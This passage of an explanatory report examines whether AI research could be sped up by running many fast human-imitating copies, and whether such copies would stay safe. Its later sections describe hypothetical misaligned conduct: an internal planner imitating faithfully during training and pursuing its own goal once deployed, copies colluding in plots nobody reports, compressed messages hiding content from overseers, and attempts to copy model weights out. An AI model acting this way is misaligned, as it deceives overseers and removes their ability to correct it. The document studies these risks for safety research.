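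On a fixed set of chips, running copies faster can reduce their number by a larger factor than it raises their speed. Dean forecast that the same hardware, using a 2027 chip, could run 440,000 copies at one speed or 1,000 copies at 30 times that speed. If λ is 0.5, the fast copies would do about 1.4 times as much research as the slow ones. If λ is 0.6, the slow copies would do about 1.3 times as much as the fast ones. Choosing between them therefore requires knowing λ to within a tenth, and nobody knows it that precisely.

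### Where estimates of λ come from

The usual starting point is a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI. Let *A* be the level of technology, for example how little computation it takes to train a model of a given ability, and *L* the amount of research labour. Then:

growth rate of *A* ∝ *L*^λ / *A*^β

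The second exponent, β, measures how much harder ideas get to find as technology advances. If labour and technology have both grown at steady rates, the growth rate of technology divided by that of labour equals λ/β. We can therefore estimate the ratio of the two exponents from historical growth rates, but not either exponent separately.

Suppose a field's research labour and its technology both triple every year. Setting both exponents to 0.3 fits this record perfectly, and so does setting both to 0.9. But if the number of researchers suddenly rose 10,000-fold, progress would at first be 16 times faster with λ at 0.3 and almost 4,000 times faster with λ at 0.9.

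Forecasters' values for λ are mostly guesses. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, set λ at 0.6 and say in a footnote that they know of no good evidence about it. Ryan Greenblatt and the forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), use numbers equivalent to a λ of 0.7 when a company grows from 800 researchers to 4,000, and 0.3 from 4,000 to 200,000. They chose the lower figure to be cautious about very large workforces.

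Any fixed value of λ may be wrong for such numbers. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. Today's engineers couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many joined the team, because they would have to find, install and test several rounds of improvements. But a constant λ above zero implies that enough engineers could. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, proposes that useful research effort is limited by the number of researchers or by "parallelization technology", whichever is scarcer. This technology is whatever helps people or machines divide up work and recombine it, such as an accurate simulator of the factory or software for coordinating teams of agents.

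If this technology improves as fast as the supply of researchers, the older models still hold. If it improves more slowly, progress may still accelerate, but later. If it improves more slowly still, automating research may bring faster growth but not runaway growth. Trammell expects copies to be much easier to coordinate than people, since they start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs instantly, which would be a large one-time gain. But copies also share their biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

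Trammell writes that the rate at which this technology improves "has barely been studied", and suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for the same length of time. Zhan and colleagues' coding experiment came close to this. Their 128 agents passed about 1.5 times as many tests as one agent, which would put λ at only 0.08 if tests passed were a fair measure of output. But the easiest tests are usually passed first, so this figure also reflects how much harder the remaining ones were, and it combines the effects of λ and β, as historical data do.

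### When experiments run short of computing power

AI researchers learn what works by training models, and experiments compete for chips with everything else a developer does. More copies would help less if they spent their time waiting for results. How much less depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) expresses with a standard economic formula:

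*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*Y* is the pace of progress, *K* the computing power for experiments and *L* the research labour, all equal to 1 today. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how easily one input replaces the other. When ρ is close to 0, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*, so extra labour always helps, though by less and less. When ρ is below 0, no amount of labour can raise the pace above a certain maximum. The table shows how many times faster progress becomes if computing power stays fixed, ignoring the parallelisation penalty.

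| ρ | 900 times as much labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | No limit |
| −0.1 | 17 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |

Forethought, a research organisation, was responding to an Epoch AI blog post arguing that limited computing power could soon halt any acceleration. Epoch noted that nobody had a good estimate for AI research, so it used one for American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Forethought reports that estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15.

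These estimates come from settings in which labour per machine varied by about a factor of two, whereas a workforce of copies might increase it by a factor of thousands. They also measure only the effect of more workers, not of faster or cleverer ones. And a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of trying an idea on a small model first. For these reasons, Forethought thinks ρ for AI research probably lies between −0.2 and 0. It gives a 10–40% chance that better software alone will bring the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training computation within a year, despite any shortage of computing power.

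A sceptic can answer that the scarce input is experiments almost as large as the biggest training runs, since small models may not show what will work on large ones. Forethought replies that the world could run far more of these experiments ten years ago than now, because the largest runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet progress has not slowed. This is a good argument against an extreme bottleneck but a weaker one against a moderate bottleneck, because the number of researchers was growing quickly over the same period and may have made up for the drop in possible experiments.

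*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) was the first attempt to measure how easily labour and computing power replace each other in AI companies. In their main model, Whitfill and Wu found easy substitution, but they found almost none when they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments. In that case, extra thinking would be nearly useless without extra chips. They had little data, particularly on wages and on computing power for research.

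Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reaches the most pessimistic conclusion about human-quality systems. It argues that a developer should run no copies at all if their ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers, because every copy takes up chips that could have run experiments. It quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that ten times as much computing power would make the work five times faster.

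That guess gives copies more scope to speed up research than the article does. It implies an exponent of 0.7 for computing power, which leaves 0.3 for labour if doubling both would double the pace. With 900 times as much labour, progress would still be 7.7 times faster. Copies can also save computing power by finding bugs before a long run starts or stopping a hopeless run early. At least one developer, OpenAI, has made the opposite choice. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

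In other sciences, laboratories and equipment take the place of chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives cognitive labour an exponent of 0.7 in these sciences, because labour accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development. With that exponent, 900 times as much cognitive labour in the same laboratories would produce 117 times as much research effort, which would make progress about 17 times as fast if λ is 0.6. These figures are probably too high, because the 70% includes wages for manual work and the formula assumes that a shortage of equipment never sets a maximum on research effort.

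### How much faster the first copies would make research

Davidson and Houlden imagine an AI company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This provides 900 times as much labour at the same quality, so it stays within the human-quality ceiling. They assume a ρ of 0, which gives labour an exponent of 0.5. The 30-fold increase in speed then makes progress 30^0.5 = 5.5 times faster. The 30-fold increase in number, with λ at 0.6, makes it only 30^(0.5 × 0.6) = 2.8 times faster. Together, the two increases make progress about 15 times faster.

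Davidson and Houlden compare this estimate with others. Five AI researchers, asked directly about the same scenario, gave answers that implied about 10 times faster software progress. When the same five were asked separately about each source of improvement, such as fewer bugs or smaller experiments, their answers implied a factor of 28. A third calculation, based on a survey about working with less computing power, gives 21. Davidson and Houlden settle on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements by then.

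Greenblatt and Lifland instead imagine a company whose staff are slower than people. They compare three companies with the same total computing power. The first row of the table represents thinking speed. AutomatedCorp's staff think 50 times as fast as people, so they have the equivalent of 50 years to work in each calendar year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
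| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a leading AI company | A normal mix after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve very little in its week, even with 500 million chips. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would make the same progress in a tenth of its year or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so it should also make research at least ten times faster, and their best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who expects limited computing power to cancel most of the benefit of AutomatedCorp's staff should explain why SlowCorp's plentiful computing power wouldn't make up for its lack of time.

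One possible explanation is that today's companies have already balanced their staff against their chips, much as a farm with the right amount of water would lose most of its wheat if the supply fell to a hundredth but would hardly grow more if it rose 100-fold. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* answers that computing power for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without becoming useless, so the present balance is unlikely to be special. A commenter objects that the number of experiments near the largest scale did not grow over that time, and doubts that anyone could have invented reasoning models by experimenting on something as small as GPT-2. Another comment suggests that fast researchers could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments close to its size. It estimates that this would set them back a little over four years of progress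 in algorithms, which they might soon make up.

The thought experiment is more useful for exposing inconsistent intuitions than for producing a number. People need time to get started on a project, so they get much less than a fiftieth of a year's work done in a week, and Greenblatt and Lifland accept that this makes the first step harsher than the second. Still, it is hard to expect AutomatedCorp to make only ordinary progress, even though none of its researchers is better than the best humans.

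### Whether the speed-up would feed on itself

Faster research leads to better software, which can supply more or better AI researchers. If each improvement makes the next one come sooner, progress accelerates without extra chips. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion.

Davidson and Houlden describe the feedback with a number *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software "doubles" when the same chips can run twice as many copies, or when some other improvement is equally useful. As Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains, the threshold is one. Above it, progress speeds up, and below it, progress gradually slows. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the time each doubling takes is the time of the one before multiplied by:

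2^(0.3 × (1/*r* − 1))

Their median for *r* is 1.2, so each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. At the bottom of their range, 0.4, each takes 37% longer. They also expect *r* to fall as software approaches the limits of what any algorithm could do, which they place between a million and 10^16 times beyond the first fully automated research.

After running the model many times with different values, they conclude that a software intelligence explosion has about a 60% chance of packing more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of packing in more than ten. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact figures.

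The imitation ceiling would change this result more than any of the stated uncertainties. The calculation starts from an estimate for image-recognition software, where each doubling of researchers went with 1.4 doublings in training efficiency. The 1.4 is then doubled to 2.8, because efficient training also yields a more capable model, and better researchers are worth more than additional ones. Several further adjustments bring the figure down to 1.2.

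Under the ceiling, more efficient training would let a smaller model reach the same quality rather than produce better researchers. Davidson and Houlden estimate that this is worth only half a doubling in the number of copies. The 1.4 would then become 0.7 instead of 2.8, and their later adjustments mostly lower it further. Running models more efficiently could raise it again, but probably not by enough to sustain the acceleration. On these numbers, human-quality copies could make AI research several times faster before the gains tailed off. Most of the explosion in their model comes from AI researchers becoming better than human ones.

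Cunningham and colleagues point out a similar possibility in their economic model. If there were a hard limit on what AI models could do, algorithms might keep improving at an accelerating rate while the AI models' abilities did not.

### What laboratories have measured

By 2026 AI was already doing part of this work, so economists could compare the models with evidence from inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers: how much algorithms improve for each increase in research effort, how much research effort grows when models become more capable, and how much more capable models become when algorithms improve. If the product is greater than one, progress can sustain its own acceleration.

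They put the first number at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been roughly tripling each year. They put the third at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The second number, the increase in AI research productivity from each extra point on the index, therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or 15%. They estimate that it has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, based on what companies report about their engineers. That is too low, though it appears to be rising.

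The reports behind the 9% are hard to interpret. Technical workers who answered a METR survey thought AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic put the multiple at about 4 for its staff using Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026. Lines of code added per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But people often misjudge their own productivity, and eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research.

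Even an accurate productivity figure would not show how much faster the whole company progresses. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace would take about ten times the fourfold productivity gain it observed, or about 40-fold. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, doubts the fourfold figure but thinks that making staff five times as fast would double the pace. If the pace rises as a power of labour, Anthropic's estimate implies an exponent of 0.19 and Redwood's an exponent of 0.43. Making staff 30 times as fast would then multiply the pace by 1.9 under Anthropic's estimate and by 4.3 under Redwood's. This disagreement is much the same as the one about ρ. A developer could narrow it by giving some teams extra AI labour and others extra computing power, then comparing the results.

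The research tasks that AI can do are also changing quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of whether AI systems can reproduce research results. The systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost mastered the test 15 months later. Reproducing a result is useful, but it is easier to check than a decision about which experiment to run next.

### Whether copies could end the ceiling

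Bostrom's argument implies that a ceiling on what imitators can do directly need not limit what they can build. For example, the designers of AlphaGo Zero did not need to play Go at its level to write its training program. A workforce of human-quality copies could start from the same reinforcement learning papers that developers have already used to go beyond imitation.

The production function then gives a rough estimate of how long a ceiling might last. Suppose today's researchers would need ten years to develop a general AI that does not depend on imitation. At Davidson and Houlden's median speed-up of eight, copies would need about 15 months. If computing power limited the speed-up to two, they would need five years. Both times are short by historical standards, even though the copies never do anything a good human researcher couldn't.

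A likely target would be an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, because a system that learned quickly from its own experience would need less human writing. Forethought's newsletter argues that copies could develop such an algorithm entirely inside a data centre and that it would very likely work on real-world tasks too. The copies could also test it on some of those tasks and correct it.

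However, this assumes that the copies can do every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that all need doing, some of which only people can do. Greater efficiency supplies more AI labour for the tasks that AI can already do, while greater capability reduces the share left to people. If imitation produces excellent programmers that are poor judges of which ideas deserve a year's work, extra copies will write more code, but the pace of research will still be limited by how quickly people can choose among ideas, much as the serial part of a program limits its speedup in Amdahl's law.

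Copies might also exceed the human-quality ceiling in some fields but not in others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI could become superhuman at the narrow abilities, where tests are easy to run, with little effect on the broad ones. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, likewise argues that automating research is not sufficient for superintelligence. A new AI design that gets the top score on every coding test may still give legal advice no better than a good lawyer's, and researchers who want to improve the advice will need a way to recognise better advice.

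Steven Byrnes thinks this line of argument concerns the wrong kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence, with or without reinforcement learning. He expects superintelligence to come from an undiscovered type of learning algorithm that works more like the human brain. His main evidence is that one basic brain design, with little evolution since our common ancestor with chimpanzees, was enough for people to invent farming, science and computers.

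He estimates that once such an algorithm does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of research. By his account, the same step takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*. He also guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system of this kind.

If he is right about the amount of work, large numbers of copies would hardly affect whether the last step gets done, but warning time would differ greatly. Thirty people could do 30 person-years of research in about a year if the work divided perfectly, and in about five and a half years with λ at 0.5. With the same λ, a thousand copies would need almost a year at human speed and less than two weeks at 30 times human speed.

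Copies could matter more for finding the algorithm, which researchers have failed to do despite decades of work. Byrnes expects language models to help only in the way that research tools such as Google and the programming library PyTorch do. Even if they did find the algorithm, he says, he would be more concerned with what came afterwards. But if his estimates are right, copies would be well suited to the search. One graphics card would be enough to test an idea, so a shortage of computing power would not hold them back, and a successful test would be hard to miss.

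## Whether fast and numerous imitations would stay as safe as people

Delegating AI research to millions of imitations of people would be less risky if they behaved like the people they imitate. Few people attempt anything catastrophic, and others usually stop those who do. But no person has thought 30 times as fast as everyone else while working alongside a million duplicates, so human behavior may be a poor guide to what such imitations would do.

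### The argument from human history

The main defence of imitators is Cohen and Hutter's argument that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, so a good imitation of a person probably wouldn't either. They add that very few people with such control would accept human extinction, so a model that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would be a terrible imitation of anyone. Because training pushes the model towards being indistinguishable from a person, anyone who predicts disaster needs a careful argument for every step.

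Most of the arguments Cohen and Hutter answer involve a hidden part of the model with its own goal. Suppose a model develops an internal planner because planning helps it predict what people write. The planner might work out that it is running on a computer, imitate people faithfully during training so that training doesn't change it, and pursue its own goal once the model is in use. Cohen and Hutter reply that the planner has no reason to form these beliefs. Its choices have only ever affected the computation of the next prediction, so the simplest explanation of their effects includes nothing else. During training, the planner would also only approve imitations that another part of the network had produced. They write that "a rock could do that", and expect training to replace the planner with something simpler. They are less confident in this last reply than in the others because it depends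 on how the network is built.

Cohen and Hutter consider the objection that someone could prompt an imitator to continue a story in which an AI takes over the world. They reply that the model would write what a human author would write, and human authors can't come up with a plan that works. This is convincing for one author. But a million copies of that author at 30 times human speed would do 30 million hours of thinking in an hour, or about 15,000 working years, and could test parts of the plan as they went. They might fail too, but a single author's failure doesn't show that they would.

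The main premise has the same gap, because it compares one imitator with one human. Groups of people have conquered continents and destroyed other peoples, which no individual could have done. *AGIs as collectives* (Ngo 2020) argues that chimpanzees lost out to millions of humans who learned from each other over many generations and became far more capable as a group than any member, rather than to one human clever enough to take over the world.

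### Whether people are safe or merely weak

In a 2024 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, Matthew Barnett agreed that imitators are probably safe but found the paper's reasoning weak. He argued that nobody has controlled all of humanity because nobody has been able to, so we have "zero data" on what a person would do with the opportunity. A good imitation of someone who would seize it would seize it too. Barnett thinks imitators are probably safe because he doubts imitation will make them very powerful. Speed and copies would weaken that reason, and he considers it unsound to rely on a lack of power in the long run anyway.

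Vasco Grilo, who had posted the paper, replied that people become less eager for more wealth once they have plenty. Someone who received $10 million would probably invest it and live well, without taking big risks for a chance at $10 trillion, and he thought a good imitation would have the same attitude. He also expected many imitators, none of which would become enormously powerful overnight, so they would limit what any one of them could do. Barnett thought this view of people was too generous. He would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent, provided they could get it and spend it freely.

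Neither had evidence for a figure, but even Barnett's 10% has very different consequences for people and for copies. Among 100 people picked at random, at least one would almost certainly be willing to take the money, and dozens of others might object. If 100 copies all imitate one person picked at random, there is a 90% chance none would take it and a 10% chance all would.

In the same discussion, Geoffrey Miller also pointed out that some people, including certain religious extremists and radical environmentalists, want most of humanity dead, and that a model could imitate them. Grilo answered that such groups can't afford to train the strongest models, since Google's Gemini had already cost $630 million. But they may not need to train one, because a model trained on internet text has learned from a good deal of extremist writing, and a prompt might be enough to make it write like one of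 those authors. A developer can prevent this by choosing whom the model imitates, but then safety depends on that choice as well as on the imitation. If the weights leaked, a thief could make the model imitate an extremist and run as many copies as the available chips allowed.

In *AI safety seems hard to measure*, Holden Karnofsky describes a related difficulty that he calls the King Lear problem. Lear had to decide how much power to give each daughter before he could see how she would treat him once he had given it up. Good behaviour while people are in control is weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards, and nobody can run a clean test. *Human safety problem*, a wiki page that collects remarks on the subject, includes the pessimistic thought that human friendliness is largely a tool for cooperating with people of similar power. If so, one imitation with a person's resources would probably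 stay friendly, but a large group of fast ones might not, even if every imitation were accurate.

Wei Dai, who wrote many of the posts in the LessWrong collection *Human-AI Safety*, doubts that people are reliably safe even when they mean well. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and he sees no reason why human values should be different. AI could give people power faster than they could adapt their moral ideas, or produce arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. He concludes that people probably behave sensibly in only a small range of the situations they could face. A perfect imitation of a person would have the same limits, and a fast one would reach them sooner.

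Another researcher answered that people can often tell when a situation is strange and then reason about it explicitly, which has worked well even far from the conditions in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that confusion is a useful warning but thought it failed too often, and gave Nazism and cults as examples. Speed might help, because a copy running at 30 times human speed could spend a 40-hour working week considering an odd request and still answer in 80 minutes. Having many copies would make the problem worse, since an argument that misled one would probably mislead the rest, and an attacker could keep testing arguments on a private copy until one worked.

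### What identical copies share

Suppose 1,000 workers each face the same decision, and each has a 1% chance of getting it badly wrong. The table compares workers whose errors are independent with copies that always make the same choice.

| | Independent workers | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number who go wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that nobody goes wrong | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that more than half go wrong | Almost zero | 1% |

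Real copies would fall somewhere between the two columns because they work from different prompts and notes. The average amount of harm is the same in both columns, so the kind of workforce a company has hardly matters for small mistakes like a wrongly approved refund, but it matters a great deal for harm that requires many participants. If a plot needs 100 people and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If the plotters are copies that would all make the same decision, the chance is 95%.

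Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario *AI 2027*, applied this to the whole world in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. If one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, he said, about ten minds decide almost everything. Grilo's hope that imitators would restrain one another depends on more variety than that. Companies could have models from several developers check each other's work, although those models would have learned from much of the same text.

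Ngo expects a group of AIs to pursue goals less single-mindedly than one system that could do the same work, because the group's members may have different goals. Their goals are less likely to differ if they all start as copies of one model. He also describes how a group could behave worse than its members. Competition between companies has made humanity more dangerous to chimpanzees, though no company wanted to harm them, and competition between AIs might similarly make AIs as a group more dangerous to people.

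One advantage of a group is that people may be able to supervise it by reading the messages its members have to send each other, whereas the parts of a single large system can communicate in ways that nobody understands. Ngo suggests that limiting how much the members can send might make the messages clearer. A commenter on *AGIs as collectives* points out that this could instead make them harder to read, because efficiently compressed messages look like random noise to anyone without the key.

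Correcting a group may be harder than correcting one system. When a team does something bad, the training program has to determine which member's behaviour to change. In Ngo's example, an agent starts to learn a useful skill and disrupts its teammates while it is still clumsy, so the team's reward falls and the agent learns to stop trying. But copies that share weights are easy to update. Once a developer has found and fixed a fault, every copy can receive the correction the same day, which is faster than any employer could correct a whole workforce.

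Developers can also miss faults that appear only in groups. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) warns that general intelligence might first emerge from groups of less capable agents working together. A developer could then test each model thoroughly before release without testing the group that has general intelligence. Some conduct also appears only in groups. Testing a single copy of o3 could not have revealed the bargaining that Yadav and colleagues observed, because bargaining requires more than one agent.

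An experiment testing whether copies behave differently in a group would have to account for the group having more chances to break a rule. If a lone agent breaks a rule in 2% of runs, then ten agents working separately will include at least one rule-breaker in about 18% of runs (1 − 0.98^10), as long as their lapses are independent. A team of ten that broke the rule in 18% of runs would therefore be no worse than its members. A rate of 40% would mean that working as a team encouraged rule-breaking, and a rate of 5% would mean that the members restrained one another. Running ten separate copies as well as the team would show whether their lapses tend to happen together.

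### Long runs and unfamiliar situations

Imitation works best in situations like those in the training examples. A copy that makes one odd decision can end up somewhere no person in the data has been, where it is more likely to make another. Suppose it has a small probability ε of going off course at each step and, in the worst case, never recovers. Over *T* steps, the average number of steps it spends off course is roughly:

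ε*T*²/2

This holds as long as ε*T* is well below 1. If ε is one in 10,000, a run of 100 steps includes half a bad step on average, but a run of 1,000 steps includes about 48, almost 100 times as many. Real models do better than this because people often write about noticing and correcting their mistakes, so a model can learn to imitate recovery.

Speed makes long runs more common. A copy running at 30 times human speed does 720 hours of thinking in a day, more than four months of full-time work. Very little text records what one person thought over months without sleep, friends or anything else to do. Replacing each copy early would help, since ten fresh copies that each took 100 steps would spend about five steps off course in total, instead of 48 for one copy that took all 1,000. Tan and colleagues found that restarts also improved their agents' results. But a fresh copy starts with only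 the notes it is given, so restarts would suit work that divides into short pieces better than a long piece of original research.

Repeated distillation creates a similar risk. A new model that imitates a team of older ones also copies any drift they already had from the original person, and it may add more. Even a strong guarantee about one round of imitation would not cover 25 rounds in a row.

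### How much people could check

A person reviewing text at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day reads about 160,000 tokens. One copy that writes 50 tokens a second around the clock would need 27 such reviewers. Reading the 19 trillion tokens a day that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025 would take almost 120 million reviewers.

Most of this text doesn't need a human reader, and reading a random sample catches common faults quickly, but rare faults are harder to catch. Suppose a company runs a million sessions a day, one session in 10,000 contains a serious fault, and reviewers read one session in 1,000. There would be 100 faulty sessions a day, and reviewers would find one about every ten days, after around 1,000 had occurred. If 1,000 employees each did one session a day and made the same mistake at the same rate, there would be about one faulty session in those ten days. The delay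 might be acceptable for rude emails, but not for attempts to copy the model's weights to an outside server.

Copies could read everything the other copies write, and would be good at catching random mistakes but much worse at catching mistakes they would have made themselves. People could instead insist on approving any action that is hard to undo, such as a large payment or a change to how the next model is trained. This would keep people in charge of the most important decisions, but the copies would have to wait for answers, and a company racing against others might not be willing to accept the delay.

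### Imitations as safety researchers

If imitations are at least safer than the systems that come after them, people could use them to prepare for those systems. Cole Wyeth, a researcher who studies the theory of AI agents, thinks faithful imitation may be the easiest way to get an AI that people can trust. Any AI that serves a person's values needs a detailed model of that person and has to care about what the model contains. The second requirement is surprisingly hard to meet. An imitation avoids it because it only runs the model of the person, which already includes the person's values. As computers improve, the imitation could run faster and become what Wyeth calls an effectively superhuman alignment researcher. He suspects that people overlook this approach partly because it doesn't sound sophisticated.

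In an online discussion from around 2024, one safety researcher put the chance above 90% that imitation with only a little reinforcement learning could produce AI that makes human researchers obsolete. The models would have to reason in readable text, use tools, split up tasks and vote on answers, and their developers would have to be cautious and not racing each other. Another participant mentioned AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II that began by imitating human players but needed an enormous amount of reinforcement learning to come close to the best of them. The first researcher answered that AlphaStar had far less human data to learn from than language models do, and that its games were easy to score, so anyone building a StarCraft program would have relied more on reinforcement learning.

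How much this would help depends on what else the copies are doing. Suppose riskier systems are a year away at the present pace, and copies make all AI research eight times as fast, which is Davidson and Houlden's median. The riskier systems then arrive in about six weeks. By that time safety researchers have done a year's worth of work, the same as they would have done without the copies, but anyone who needed the full year to read that work or to pass a law has had only six weeks. Copies improve safety only if developers assign a larger share of them to safety than they assign of their researchers today, or hold back the riskier systems while the copies work.

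The results would also be hard to check. A proof checker can confirm a theorem about a safety method, but no automatic test shows whether the theorem's assumptions fit a real system. If a thousand copies all miss the same flaw in a plan, their agreement will make the plan look better than it is. One precaution would be to test the copies first on old proposals whose flaws took human researchers years to find, with descriptions of those flaws removed from the training data.

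### Whether an imitation could keep learning

Wyeth and Abram Demski set out a more ambitious plan in 2025. A trusted person consults an AI slightly smarter than they are, following rules designed so that bad advice can't be expected to harm them. A new model then learns to imitate the person together with the adviser, takes over the person's role, and consults an adviser slightly smarter than itself. Wyeth relied on Cohen and Hutter for the claim that the imitation step is safe. He put the chance of catastrophic failure at around 25% even if everyone did everything right, though he thought people might be able to recover from it.

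Steven Byrnes objected that imitation would throw away the ability to figure out new things, which he considers more central to general intelligence than knowing how to do many things. Imitation can capture what a person knows at one moment. But people change as they learn over weeks and months of work on a hard problem, while a language model's weights stay fixed as it works. He concluded that each imitation step would be a "giant and unrecoverable step backwards in capabilities".

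Wyeth replied that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person should learn too. Byrnes offered a test case based on AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess. In it, AlphaZero trains until its chess rating is 2500, the level of a human grandmaster, and another model studies records of its whole development up to that point. Byrnes was sure that this second model couldn't continue the improvement to a rating of 3500 just by predicting what comes next, without any training on the results of new games. A player rated 2500 would expect to score about 0.3% against one rated 3500.

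Wyeth first called the claim about chess "certainly false" as well. Byrnes then asked why an imitator should be able to continue humanity's progress in a field such as AI alignment, since that progress also came from a learning process. Wyeth said he had taken the chess question to be about present systems. He thought a future imitator could do it if it had a chess simulator and played about as many practice games as AlphaZero. Byrnes considered it implausible that a pure imitator could make such progress in either chess or alignment. He thinks that what a language model works out within a prompt resembles what people figure out in seconds, and that extending this to months would take a kind of learning that isn't imitation.

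A developer could add such learning, but Byrnes pointed out that the safety argument would then no longer apply. He gave the example of a program that learns to play Pac-Man from people who are always nice to the ghosts. At first the program is nice to them too, but if it then keeps learning from its score, it will quickly start eating them, because that earns points.

Wyeth wanted to avoid this by training the model to imitate how people learn as well. The model would still update itself as it worked, but it would make the updates a person would make. If this worked, it would answer Byrnes's objection. But training data contain what people wrote before and after they learned something, and hardly anything about what changed in their heads in between. A partial test would be to train a model on the first three years of a scientist's notebooks, let it work on the same problems, and see whether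 its ideas developed as the scientist's did in the fourth year.

Byrnes then asked why Wyeth needed the rest of the plan. If it were possible to imitate an adult, Joe, including how he learns, people could run a million copies of him at 100 times human speed and have them work on AI risk. Wyeth agreed that this would be powerful but saw two problems. Nobody has lived for 1,000 years, so it isn't clear what a faithful imitation of Joe would do after that long. Running the copies for less time would be safer, but he expected them to be much less capable than other systems that developers could build more easily. He later came to doubt his own plan as well, because it is hard to limit how much computation an adviser built from a language model has absorbed during training.

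Imitators run for short periods stay close to the people they learned from, but they may be unable to complete long original research projects. Letting them run longer and keep learning might produce the research, but their training to imitate people would no longer be enough reason to trust them with it. Dividing the research into short pieces, with good notes passed between them, could avoid this tradeoff. Experiments on splitting tasks suggest that this works well when somebody already knows how to divide the problem, which is seldom true of safety research.

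### Whether dangerous goals or superhuman results come first

Yudkowsky expects that a good enough imitator would eventually contain a powerful planner that had worked out how to imitate people. Paul Christiano, in an exchange with him, thought the important question was when this would happen. People will have time to use imitators for superhuman work only if the imitators can do that work before they develop misaligned goals of their own.

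Christiano distinguished a model that plans because it is imitating people who plan from one that imitates people because its own planning favours doing so. He considered existing language models much closer to the first kind. The easiest way to get them to solve a problem is to have them imitate a person solving it, and it is much harder to do so by giving them a text in which predicting the next words requires a solution. He treated each stronger model that still works this way as weak evidence that the change to the second kind will come late, and he suggested even odds as a starting point for anyone without a better argument.

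A reader objected that superhuman behaviour requires powerful planning, so the planner would have to come first. The reply was that a fast imitation of subhuman behaviour can already be superhuman. The reader doubted that speeding up a narrow system would ever produce general intelligence, but that doubt applies less to an imitator that is already as broadly skilled as a person.

Another participant tried to say when the change would happen. An accurate model of a human brain is extremely complicated, and a training process that favours simple explanations will not produce one if something simpler predicts people equally well. A general reasoner that understood why people are the way they are, for example through their evolution, might be simpler. On this account, the danger begins roughly when a model can work out features of human minds from its knowledge of the rest of the world. The participant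 thought language models had not reached that point, but could not name a test that would show when they had.

If that is right, running more copies of a modest imitator, or running it faster, is safer in this one respect than training a better imitator. Neither requires the model to make more sophisticated predictions, so neither should make the planner more likely to emerge. Repeated distillation does require more sophisticated predictions, because each new model has to predict the work of a more capable team than the last one did.
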